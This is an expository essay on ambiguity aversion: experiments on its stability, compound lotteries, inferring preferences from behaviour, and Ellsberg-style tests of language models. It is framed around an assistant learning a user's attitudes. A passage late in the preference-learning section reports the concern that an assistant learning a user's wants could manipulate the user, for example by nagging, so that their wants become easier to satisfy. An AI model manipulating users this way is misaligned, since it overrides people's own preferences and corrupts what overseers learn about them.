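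The groups summarise a continuous spread, but they predict behaviour outside the survey. People in the averse group were 23 percentage points less likely than those in the near-neutral group to own risky assets, and still 8 points less likely after the researchers allowed for wealth, education, risk aversion and other differences. If the same numbers applied to skin creams, an average member of the averse group would choose the newer cream, with an estimated success rate of 55 percent, over one with a known rate of 49 percent about one time in five. An assistant that assumed every user was averse would misjudge most of them.

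It is harder to tell from the data whether people's attitudes stay the same over time. Aversion in the first three rounds correlated at only about 0.25 with aversion in the last three, and the correlation for insensitivity was 0.36. Studies of risk aversion find similar correlations. But a low correlation doesn't show that people changed. If everyone's attitude were fixed but accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, scores from two rounds would still correlate at 0.25.

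To separate change from noise, von Gaudecker and colleagues tested whether a person's answers in one early round predicted later rounds as well as they predicted another early round. If attitudes had drifted, the link to the later rounds would have been weaker. It was hardly weaker, with adjusted figures between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 means no drift. The population's average aversion fell slightly over the six rounds, apart from a temporary rise in May 2020, just after the pandemic shook the stock market.

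This is good evidence that part of the attitude lasts for years, but one round of questions still isn't a good guide to a particular person. Suppose the average aversion index is 0.07 and a user scores 0.27 in one round. If only a quarter of the variation in scores is lasting, the best estimate of the user's lasting index is $0.07 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.12$. If the user averaged 0.27 over six rounds, the estimate would be about 0.20.

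In one round, participants also bet on how warm the coming Dutch winter would be. After a similar correction for noise, differences between participants in ambiguity aversion carried over fully from bets on shares to bets on the weather (a coefficient of 1.04, where 1 means complete transfer). Differences in insensitivity carried over less, with a coefficient of 0.60. This makes sense if insensitivity partly reflects perceived ambiguity, since a person may find share prices more ambiguous than the weather, or the reverse.

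This result gives some support for an assistant's using choices between creams to book a hotel. It shows that ambiguity aversion carries over between sources of uncertainty. But both sets of bets paid €20, so it leaves open whether the aversion carries over from money to health. On Bradley's theory, people value chances of different goods differently, so they could have the same attitude to two bets for the same money but a different attitude when health is at stake.

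### Two months with the same urns

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the Dutch one. Duersch, Römer and Roth (2017), in *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences*, asked people to bet on three-colour urns over two months. Only 57 percent of choices showed the same attitude throughout, compared with 75 percent when people made the choices back to back. The consistency of their attitudes to *known* odds didn't change significantly.

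The draft *Intertemporal stability of ambiguity preferences* (Duersch, Römer and Roth, 2013) reports an experiment with 110 participants in Heidelberg, 105 of whom came back for a second session. The researchers kept some of the urns and photographed them so that participants could check that nobody had tampered with the contents. Participants were no more consistent about the same physical urn than about a new one with the same description.

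Someone choosing at random would show the same attitude twice 37.5 percent of the time, so 57 percent is clearly better than chance. A stricter benchmark uses the mix of attitudes in the draft, where about 54 percent of choices were averse, 37 percent neutral and 10 percent seeking. If people's answers on the two dates had kept those proportions but been otherwise unrelated, they would have matched about 44 percent of the time. The observed 57 percent is a little under a quarter of the way from 44 percent to perfect agreement.

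This is close to the Dutch correlation of 0.25. The two statistics are different, and one study tested students in a laboratory while the other used a national sample, but the raw results look similar. The disagreement between the studies is mainly about what counts as change.

Answers correlate much more strongly within a session than across months. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, measured students' aversion twice in one session and found correlations of 0.77 for urns and 0.68 for share prices. In the Dutch data, aversion to bets on shares had a correlation of roughly 0.6 with aversion to bets on the weather measured in the same round, compared with 0.25 for bets on shares in different rounds.

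The simplest explanation is that people's answers have a part that lasts for years and a part that lasts only for one sitting, which might be a mood, a way of thinking about the problem that happened to occur to them, or a memory of their previous answer. Von Gaudecker and colleagues treat the short-lived part as measurement error and find almost perfect stability, whereas Duersch and colleagues count it as a change in attitude and find a lot of instability. Both approaches are reasonable given what each study set out to measure. An assistant making many small purchases over a year would do better to follow the lasting part, because the short-lived part will have changed by the time most of the purchases arrive.

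Memory may account for some of the consistency. In the Heidelberg experiment, people who correctly recalled their earlier choices after two months were about as consistent as they had been at the start, while those who didn't recall them were hardly more consistent than if they had chosen at random. People with firm attitudes may find their choices easier to remember, or people who remember a choice may simply repeat it. An assistant remembers every purchase, so if it reminds the user of the last one before asking about the next, it could create the consistency it is trying to measure.

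Other researchers have asked whether people are ambiguity averse across different problems, a stricter test than repeating one problem. Duersch and colleagues report that Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found only weak evidence of consistent ambiguity aversion when they compared two related kinds of choice. They also cite Stahl, who classed 60 percent of participants as choosing almost at random and only 12 percent as ambiguity averse.

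A stable but mild attitude would produce results like these. Suppose the person with indices of 0.15 and 0.25 gives answers that vary as much as those of the Dutch averse group. They would choose a known one-third chance over a bet on one of three events they consider equally likely about 59 percent of the time. They would choose a known two-thirds chance over a bet on two of those events about 80 percent of the time. They would make both choices less than half the time, even though their attitude never changed. An experimenter who required both choices before calling someone averse would usually miss this person.

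### Fifty choices in one sitting

If ambiguity unsettles people, their choices should be less orderly when the odds are unknown. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ever since Ellsberg* with data from 154 people who each made 50 investment decisions. For each decision, they spent a budget on three kinds of ticket, only one of which would pay. One kind had a known one-third chance of paying, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two-thirds. Ticket prices changed with each decision. Another 168 people made the same sort of decisions knowing that every kind had a one-third chance.

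Dembo and colleagues scored how well a theory fit each person's 50 decisions by the share of the budget the person would have to be wasting for the theory to explain them all. A score of 0.9 means the theory fits if the person wasted up to 10 percent. For subjective expected utility, scores were very similar under unknown and known odds. Only 20 of the 154 people made choices that any well-behaved utility function could explain perfectly, so a large part of the misfit has nothing to do with ambiguity.

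Ambiguity still matters in these data. When all three kinds of ticket have the same known chance, buying more tickets of an expensive kind than of a cheaper one is a mistake. When only one kind has known odds, a person may pay extra for it to avoid the others. So similar-looking departures from expected utility can be errors in the first experiment and reflect an attitude to ambiguity in the second. Under unknown odds, 29 percent of people scored above 0.9 for subjective expected utility. The share rose to 40 percent under a model that gives extra weight to the worse of the two unknown outcomes, and to 68 percent under the broadest class of models that allow for ambiguity attitudes.

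The best-fitting extra weight was usually small, which suggests mild aversion on average, but a few people were much more averse. One participant bought nearly equal numbers of the two unknown kinds in almost every decision, which guarantees nearly the same payout whichever of them wins. This person's choices scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.85 for the model with the extra weight. An assistant could easily recognise such a user from fifty choices. But all fifty came from one sitting, so they may reflect the short-lived part of the attitude as well as the lasting part.

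### Trouble with compound lotteries

Some of the ambiguity aversion that persists might be difficulty with compound lotteries, which have more than one stage, with known chances at each. An urn with unknown contents looks rather similar, because some process sets the mix of colours before a draw picks one.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked 142 people to price bets on four urns of ten red and black balls. The first held five of each colour, and the second held an unknown mix. For the third, a ticket numbered from 0 to 10 would decide the number of red balls. The fourth would be all red or all black with equal probability. The first, third and fourth urns each give a 50 percent chance of winning, so people who work out the overall chance and care only about that should price bets on these three the same.

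*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) reports a similar test on 115 students in France.

| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Priced all the known-odds bets the same | 23 | 17 |
| Priced the unknown urn the same as the simple known one | 28 | 30 |
| Did both | 22 | 13 |

In Halevy's data, people who had one of the two abilities usually had the other. Some accounts describe the 113 people who showed neither as ambiguity averse, but that group includes anyone who priced the unknown urn *higher* than the first.

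The strict definition of "the same" probably partly explains this pattern. A person whose prices vary slightly for no particular reason fails both tests, and someone careful enough to name the same price three times will often name it a fourth time. But noise can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv that corrected for measurement error and still found a correlation of 0.86 between aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to ambiguity.

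The link was weaker in France. Of the 17 students who handled the compound lotteries consistently, four were still averse to ambiguity, and all four were advanced engineering students from an elite school. Among engineers in general, 20 percent were neutral to ambiguity, compared with 37.5 percent of other students. Four people are very few, but the result fits poorly with the idea that better mathematics removes the aversion. In the Dutch panel, by contrast, the near-neutral group was the most numerate. Greater numeracy may reduce the aversion more in ordinary people than in those who are already highly numerate.

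Complexity may have more to do with insensitivity to the chance of winning. In a separate experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues offered bets on winning €50, with overall chances of 1/12, 1/2 and 11/12, as either simple or compound lotteries. On average, people valued the compound version €0.36 less at the smallest chance, €1.20 less at even odds and €2.23 less at the largest. Their valuations of the compound bets rose too slowly with the chance of winning, much as matching probabilities do when the odds are unknown, even though these odds could be calculated.

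Wu and colleagues tested whether difficulty with compound lotteries *causes* ambiguity aversion. They taught one group of students in Hamburg to work out the overall odds of compound lotteries and taught another group Dutch grammar. Both groups then chose between known odds and four kinds of bet: two on compound lotteries, one on an envelope with unknown contents and one on a Hong Kong share price. Among the students taught grammar, the correlation between aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to the unknown envelope was 0.64 for one lottery and 0.71 for the other.

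People who had learned to calculate the odds showed almost no aversion to compound lotteries. They remained about as averse to ambiguity as the other group, and the correlation between the two aversions became small and insignificant. Wu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion leads to compound-lottery aversion, rather than the reverse, because people who can't work out a compound lottery experience its odds as unknown and therefore avoid it.

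The lesson didn't cover everything a student would need for the unknown envelope. To apply the calculation there, they would have had to supply their own probabilities for the possible mixes, and nobody had taught them to do that. So the experiment rules out poor multiplication as the main cause of ambiguity aversion, but it doesn't rule out some other confusion. (In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, a lesson about the unknown bag itself did reduce the aversion.)

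Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, found a similar division among students and policy makers. Most participants combined known probabilities correctly when the arithmetic was simple. However, most did not combine probabilities they had judged themselves, and most were not neutral to ambiguity.

An assistant can therefore expect arithmetic to help with some kinds of caution more than others. Suppose a third cream works for 80 percent of people with one form of the rash and 30 percent of people with another. If 40 percent of patients have the first form, a user who can't tell which form they have may find this confusing and prefer the older cream, which has a simple 49 percent chance of working. If the assistant points out that the third cream's overall chance is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.5$, the hesitation will probably go away. With the newer cream, the user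 already has a single number, 55 percent, and hesitates because nobody is sure of it.

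## Whether choices can separate values, beliefs and mistakes

Suppose a user can bet on an urn of 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mix. An assistant compares these bets with known chances of the same prize and learns that the user's matching probability is 0.40 for each colour. These sum to less than 1, so the user is ambiguity averse. The aversion index described earlier measures how strong the aversion is, but the assistant also needs to know the reason for it, because that determines what the user would want if anything about the urn changed.

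### Four explanations of one number

The user may follow the maxmin rule and think the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. The lowest chance of drawing red is then 40 percent. The lowest chance of drawing black is also 40 percent, because an urn with 60 red balls has 40 black ones.

The user may instead think that any mix of colours is possible and give weight to the best case as well as the worst. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, a bet on either colour is worth $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$.

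The user may instead maximise expected utility and distrust whoever runs the game. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will find out which colour they picked and replace every ball of that colour, and that red and black are otherwise equally likely. The user then estimates the chance of winning as $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.40$, whichever colour they pick.

Finally, the user may trust everyone and think each colour has a 50 percent chance, but dislike betting at unknown odds. If they dislike it as much as losing 10 percentage points of the chance of winning, the bet is worth $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$.

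Suspicion is a belief, and a fixed dislike of unknown odds looks like a value. The maxmin rule and the weighted rule each combine a belief about the urn with an attitude to not knowing, and there are many combinations in between. If the user thinks the chance of red is between $0.5-d$ and $0.5+d$, and puts a weight of $w$ on the worst case, a bet on either colour is worth

$$0.5 - d(2w-1)$$

This equals 0.40 whenever $d(2w-1) = 0.1$. The maxmin user has $d = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, and the user who thinks any mix is possible has $d = 0.5$ and $w = 0.6$. The values $d = 0.2$ and $w = 0.75$ fit just as well. Offering the user more choices between the urn and a known chance would not help the assistant tell these explanations apart, because they all predict the same choices.

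### Observations that tell them apart

The assistant has to change something about the bet. It could find out that the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls and tell the user. The maxmin user already believed this and stays at 0.40. The user who thought any mix was possible now has a worst case of 0.4 and a best case of 0.6, and moves to $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. A suspicious user who believes the announcement also moves to 0.48, because a cheat could now cut the chance of winning to no lower than 40 percent.

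Showing users that the urn wasn't rigged would identify the suspicious one. If somebody who can't guess which colour the user will pick seals the urn beforehand, the suspicious user moves to 0.50. The others have no reason to move, since they never suspected anyone.

The assistant could also offer a Raiffa hedge. Someone draws a ball and hides it, and then a fair coin decides whether the user has bet on red or black. The bet is worth 0.50 under both the maxmin rule and the weighted rule, because the user wins half the time whatever the urn holds. The suspicious user also values it at 0.50, because nobody could have known the colour of the bet before the draw. If the coin were flipped first, a cheat could still rig the draw. A user with a fixed dislike of unknown odds might accept that the hedge has known odds and move to 0.50, or might dislike any bet involving the urn and stay at 0.40.

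If that user moves to 0.50, the hedge can't distinguish them from the maxmin user, but a narrower range can. Told that the urn holds between 49 and 51 red balls, the maxmin user moves to 0.49, while someone whose dislike is fixed stays at 0.40 unless the odds are known exactly.

A fifth explanation is that the user has difficulty with compound lotteries. Suppose the user thinks the urn holds either 28 or 72 red balls, with equal probability. The overall chance of red is 0.50, but the user combines the two chances wrongly and gets their harmonic mean, about 0.40. A user of the smooth model with $\varphi(x) = -1/x$ would get the same figure on purpose. The assistant can tell these two users apart with a lottery in which a fair coin decides whether an urn holds 28 or 72 red balls. Because the odds are now known, the smooth model values a bet on red at 0.50, while a user who combines the chances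 wrongly still values it at 0.40.

| Explanation | At first | Told 40 to 60 red | Proof of fairness | Coin tossed after the draw | Compound lottery with known odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin rule, 40 to 60 red | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted rule, any mix | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Suspicion | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed dislike | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 or 0.50 | 0.50 |
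| Misread compound lottery | 0.40 | 0.48 or more | 0.40 | 0.40 or 0.50 | 0.40 |

These differences would affect what the assistant does. Suppose it knows that the urn is fair and holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and it must choose between a bet on red and a known 45 percent chance of winning. It should take the known chance for the maxmin user or the user with a fixed dislike, and bet on red for the suspicious user or the one who follows the weighted rule. For a user who had misread the lottery, it should probably explain the arithmetic and bet on red.

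Real users will be harder to sort. Someone could think the urn holds between 45 and 55 red balls, follow the maxmin rule, and also have a fixed dislike worth 0.05, in which case each test would move them only part of the way. People's answers also vary. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the assistant would need about 25 answers before the announcement and 25 after it to tell a move to 0.48 from no move, which is more than most people would give when choosing a skin cream.

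### What behaviour alone can't show

These tests work only because they assume a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program that assumes nothing about how people make decisions can't work out what a person wants, even if it knows what they would do in every possible situation.

They describe a person with two parts. A reward function $R$ scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner $p$ turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is the person's complete behaviour, an explanation fits when

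$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

The maxmin user at the urn presumably wants to win the prize. But someone who wanted to avoid the prize and always chose the worst option for doing so would make the same choices as this user, before and after every test in the table.

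Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help a program reject this second explanation. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both what the person wants and how they pursue it adds only two minus signs to that program. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the user wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the user wants, for its own sake, to do exactly what they do in each situation. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain. A sensible explanation must also specify other things, such as how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies.

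Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The results about simplicity assume a programming language in which basic operations are short. This mild assumption is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite.

Someone who only needs to predict a person's behaviour doesn't have to separate values, beliefs and mistakes. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. Two explanations of a person can also predict the same behaviour, but if they imply different preferences, an assistant has to pick one before it can help.

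### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it can't learn these by observation. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

In the urn case, the tests are informative if we assume that the user would rather win than lose, values simple known chances correctly, believes good evidence, and decides in the same way before and after a test. Most people would grant all four assumptions.

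Choices alone don't settle whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Suppose every test suggests a fixed dislike worth 0.10. The dislike could belong to the reward function, because the user finds betting at unknown odds unpleasant and wants to avoid it. It could also belong to the planner, as a bad habit of underrating such bets. The user's choices would be the same in both cases. An assistant should respect the user's wish to avoid something unpleasant, but it might well correct a bad habit, so it also needs an assumption about what counts as an error.

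Gilboa's test treats a choice as irrational if an analysis of it would embarrass the user. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people consider rational varies between cultures, and that the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The test could therefore give different results depending on when and how the assistant carries it out.

It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She takes the same action in both cases but reasons differently. Similarly, a user who wonders aloud who filled the urn is probably suspicious, and one who asks how few red balls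 there could be is probably thinking about the worst case. The assistant still has to assume that the user's words describe the real reasons.

An assistant that acts while it learns can also change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements, which lead people to buy a product and so make it seem that they like it. If the assistant kept nagging the user about unknown odds, the user's matching probabilities might rise to 0.50, and the assistant could conclude that the user had never minded unknown odds. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, an agent that is unsure what a person wants can do better by its own estimate if it changes the person, as long as the new wants are much easier to satisfy.

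### Learning with a wrong model of the person

In practice, designers assume some planner and accept that it is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that several reward functions may fit the same behaviour even when the planner is right, and that the program may infer the wrong reward function when it isn't. They think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so they derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the common models before a program draws false conclusions.

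Decisions under uncertainty can be especially informative, at least when the probabilities are known. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, all doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could learn how they weigh a missed heart attack against a needless treatment. When the tests leave some doubt, a doctor should treat once the chance of a heart attack reaches a threshold, and that threshold reveals how the doctor weighs the two errors.

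Their results assume that the doctor and the program both know the probabilities. To see what ambiguity does, suppose a doctor thinks a missed heart attack is four times as bad as a needless treatment. With known probabilities, this doctor would start treating at 20 percent. But suppose the doctor follows the maxmin rule and thinks every estimate could be wrong by 10 percentage points in either direction. At a best estimate of 14 percent, the true chance could be as high as 24 percent, which is the worst case for not treating, or as low as 4 percent, which is the worst case for treating. The expected losses in these two cases are equal:

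$$0.8 \times 0.24 = 0.2 \times 0.96 = 0.192$$

So the doctor starts treating at 14 percent. A program that assumed the doctor maximizes expected utility would infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack about six times as bad as a needless treatment. It could detect the error if it also had records of patients whose risk was well established, because the doctor would start treating those patients at 20 percent.

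Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of people's biases can distort a program's inferences about what they want. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or pessimism, which let them check the inferences in a way that wouldn't have been reliable with real people. When the program assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random slips, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guesses. In many cases it did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

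The biases tested included pessimism, which is fairly close to ambiguity aversion, but not ambiguity aversion itself. If the finding also holds for ambiguity aversion, an assistant needs to know that the user at the urn is weighing best and worst cases and isn't worried about cheating, but it doesn't need to know whether the user puts a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on the worst case.

A bias can even make a person easier to understand, if the program models the bias correctly. In one driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so the program learned almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching this driver removed about half of the program's uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion might help in a similar way.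 A user who maximises expected utility may have a matching probability of 0.50 for red either because they know the urn is balanced or because they have no idea what it holds. A maxmin user's matching probability is the lowest chance of red that they consider possible.

### Learning the bias from data

Designers can try to have a program learn a person's bias instead of guessing it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to model how simulated people plan their moves around a grid. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar grids, and that either the person plans fairly well or the program is told what the person wants on some of the grids. They then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing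 the inferred wants.

| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person plans perfectly apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with some wants known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what one would expect from the theorem. It is also alarming, because this program predicted behaviour better. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72 percent of the moves of a simulated person who planned perfectly, compared with 64 percent for the program that started from perfect planning. Designers who judged an assistant only by how well it predicted a user's purchases might choose the one that had learned nothing about what the user wanted.

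Shah and colleagues considered their results mixed because the network was a poor planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a program with an exact planner recovered 98 percent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 percent. That gap would probably be smaller today, since neural networks have improved greatly since 2019. But a better network would still need an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

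Singh and colleagues had a program learn attitudes to uncertainty from ten people who drove behind an erratic car in a simulator. Nobody told the drivers how likely the lead car was to brake, though they could form an impression while practising. For one very cautious driver, the program inferred a range of braking probabilities, from about 50 to 85 percent. Using this range, it predicted the driver's distance from the lead car about 22 percent more accurately than a risk-neutral model did. But the true probability was 30 percent, below that range. The driver may have been averse to ambiguity, misjudged how often the car braked, or feared a collision more than the program's model allowed for.

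A driver's beliefs and values are hard to tell apart because caution depends on how likely braking seems multiplied by how bad the consequences would be. A simpler version of the method, which covers one decision at a time, first learns these products. It then separates the probabilities from the weights on the different costs by requiring each set to add up to 1. The designers' list of costs limits how good the result can be.

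Allowing for caution can also change what a program infers about a driver's wants. For another driver, the risk-neutral model gave a weight of 0.23 to not falling behind and 0.19 to not getting too close. When the model allowed for caution, these weights became 0.64 and 0.07. The same minute of driving could come from someone who cares moderately about keeping up, or from someone who cares a great deal but is unsure what the lead car will do. The model with caution predicted this driver's distance about 13 percent better, which is a reason to prefer it. But the grid experiment shows that the model that predicts better can still be badly wrong about what a person wants.

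### Hedging across choices

These methods all assume the program knows which decision a person is making. If someone treats several choices as parts of one plan, their ambiguity aversion can disappear from the data.

Baillon and two co-authors tested this with more than 400 people. Participants chose which of two bags to draw a chip from and won money if the chip was the winning color. One bag held one red and one blue chip and paid €10. The other held two chips in any mix of red and blue and paid €10.20. Among participants who made only one choice, about 50 percent gave up the extra 20 cents for known odds. Others chose once with red as the winning color and once with blue, and a random draw decided which choice counted. Only 25 to 29 percent of them chose the known bag both times, and the share was similar when participants made six choices.

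Anyone who chose the unknown bag for both colours had a 50 percent chance of winning €10.20 whatever the bag held, because the random draw worked as a Raiffa hedge. It made little difference whether this draw took place before or after the chips came out. In a follow-up, people still showed less ambiguity aversion than when they made a single choice, even though the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the random draw, which some theories predict would spoil the hedge. Indecision may explain some of the drop, since a person who wavers is more likely to choose the known bag once than twice in a row.

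This makes the user's matching probability for the urn harder to measure. The assistant has to ask about many known chances for both colours, and it will probably pay out on only one answer. The user could then hedge by choosing the urn for both colours, so the assistant would record 0.50 for someone whose matching probability for a single bet is 0.40. Asking more questions reduces the noise in the answers but gives the user more opportunities to hedge.

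Purchase records can also mislead an assistant about a user's values. Someone who often tries unfamiliar products may expect the good surprises to make up for the bad ones. An assistant that learned from these purchases might conclude that the user doesn't mind unknown odds and accept a single large gamble that the user would have refused.

### Ellsberg choices that the standard models forbid

Some people also avoid unknown odds when no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows it. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, offered 27 students the three bets from the video experiment described earlier: white, with a known 49 percent chance of winning, and green or yellow, with unknown odds. Before the bet, another student would twice draw a ball from the unknown urn, show everyone its colour and put it back. The participants had to decide in advance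 how they would bet after each possible pair of draws.

The most popular plan, which 13 students chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. After a mixed pair, it would be better to bet on whichever colour was drawn first, although white seems sensible because one ball of each colour gives no evidence about which is more common. The two orders are equally likely, so this Raiffa hedge works like a fair coin and wins half the time. The students didn't have to worry about changing their minds later, because the experimenters carried out whatever plan they had chosen.

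Of the 27 students, 18 chose a plan when another plan was better whatever the mix of green and yellow. This is inconsistent with the maxmin rule, the weighted rule and the smooth model. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 46 to 83 percent. In the larger video experiment, fewer people passed up a coin toss. Kuzmics and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang and Yao in which 27 to 52 percent of people, depending on the version, chose a known urn that no risk-averse person should have preferred under the standard models.

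The students' answers suggest that confusion may not explain their choices, even though this problem is harder than Ellsberg's. Seventeen of them planned to bet on white after both kinds of mixed pair, and 15 of those said they would also have chosen white without seeing any draws. Only two of the nine students whose plans fit expected utility said they would have chosen white without draws. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people probably have the same reason for choosing white in both problems, and that the standard models don't capture it.

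The assistant could also use the same problem to test the user with a matching probability of 0.40. If this user would bet on white after either kind of mixed pair, they aren't following the maxmin rule or the weighted rule. Suspicion doesn't explain the choice either, unless the user thinks somebody will tamper with the urn between draws. The user may have a fixed dislike of unknown odds, may have misread a compound lottery, or may not have noticed that the order of the draws works like a coin flip. An assistant that had fitted the maxmin rule to the user's earlier choices would bet on green or yellow here, which would give the user a slightly better chance of winning but isn't what they would have chosen.

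## How assistants treat unknown odds now and how they could

The assistant described so far either learned its attitude to unknown odds from the user or was given one by its designers. Most real assistants run on large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of human text. When researchers offer these models a choice between known and unknown odds without saying how to choose, many avoid the unknown odds more consistently than people do.

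### What language models do unprompted

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered the models Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 (7 billion parameters) a bet on one of two urns, each holding 50 balls. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the prompt didn't give the mix in the other. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. Among people, the average rate of choosing the known urn was 57 percent across the 40 urn experiments that Oechssler and Roomets surveyed.

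The results varied between models. The larger Qwen3 behaved erratically. One version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, which made it look neutral.

When the odds were known, the smaller Qwen3, allowed to reason before answering, took a gamble almost exactly when the average payout was higher than the sure amount, so general caution doesn't explain the pattern. Its choices between known and unknown odds were also fairly easy to shift. When told to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. When Tak and colleagues instead added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity, it chose the known urn less often, which is also how sadness affects people.

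These models bet only on red, so a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn could have chosen the known one without any ambiguity aversion. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked about both colours when they gave Ellsberg's two-urn problem to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. All four models chose the known urn for both colours in every run. Of the study's sixteen questions on which people tend to depart from standard theory, this was the only one where all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

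Even this doesn't quite prove an Ellsberg choice. A model that gave each colour a 50 percent chance would be indifferent between the urns, and the prompt had no option for that. If it settled ties by taking the first option, it would pick the known urn both times, because that urn was listed first in both questions. But all four models picked a second-listed option elsewhere in the study, so listing order probably isn't the whole explanation.

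Neither study shows how strong the models' aversion is, because the models gave up nothing by choosing the known urn. A model that only slightly preferred known odds would still choose the known urn every time if its answers had little randomness. In Baillon's experiment, about half of the people who made a single choice gave up 20 cents for known odds. A similar test for models would raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched.

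### Where the models' aversion may come from

Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. They suspect this is partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which would teach the models human preferences.

The models may also be copying descriptions of human behavior. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this for loss aversion, not ambiguity aversion. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people tended either to avoid possible losses or to favor gambles despite them. Both models then tended to choose the same way. The size of the invented experiment, 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

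The models copied the behaviour even when it was called a bias. After reading an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed them about 1.8 times as heavily. After an abstract reporting a ratio of 1.07, its ratio was 1.04. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so they may partly have been following instructions.

Bini and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to make models more rational. They told twelve models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, and the share of rational answers to preference questions rose by about 4 percentage points. But when they added a summary of research on human biases, the share of rational answers to three questions about known risks was 29 points lower than with the instruction alone.

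Ellsberg's urns appear in many papers and textbooks, nearly all of which report that people choose the known urn. A model could easily have learned the answer from them. If so, its choice reflects what people have written about the problem and is no reason to think that avoiding unknown odds is wise or that a particular user would want it. These studies don't test that explanation for ambiguity, but their results fit it.

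How predictably a model chooses depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its answers. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of two to four gambles, some with ambiguous odds, and estimated how closely their choices followed expected utility. For two gambles that differ by 0.02 in expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates imply that GPT-4o would pick the better one about 90 percent of the time at the lowest temperature and about 74 percent at the highest. Claude showed no clear trend, though the study could have missed one.

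Helzner warns that this isn't a test of ambiguity aversion. The method assumes that a model maximises expected utility apart from random errors, so a model that avoided unknown odds would appear to have strange beliefs or to make frequent errors.

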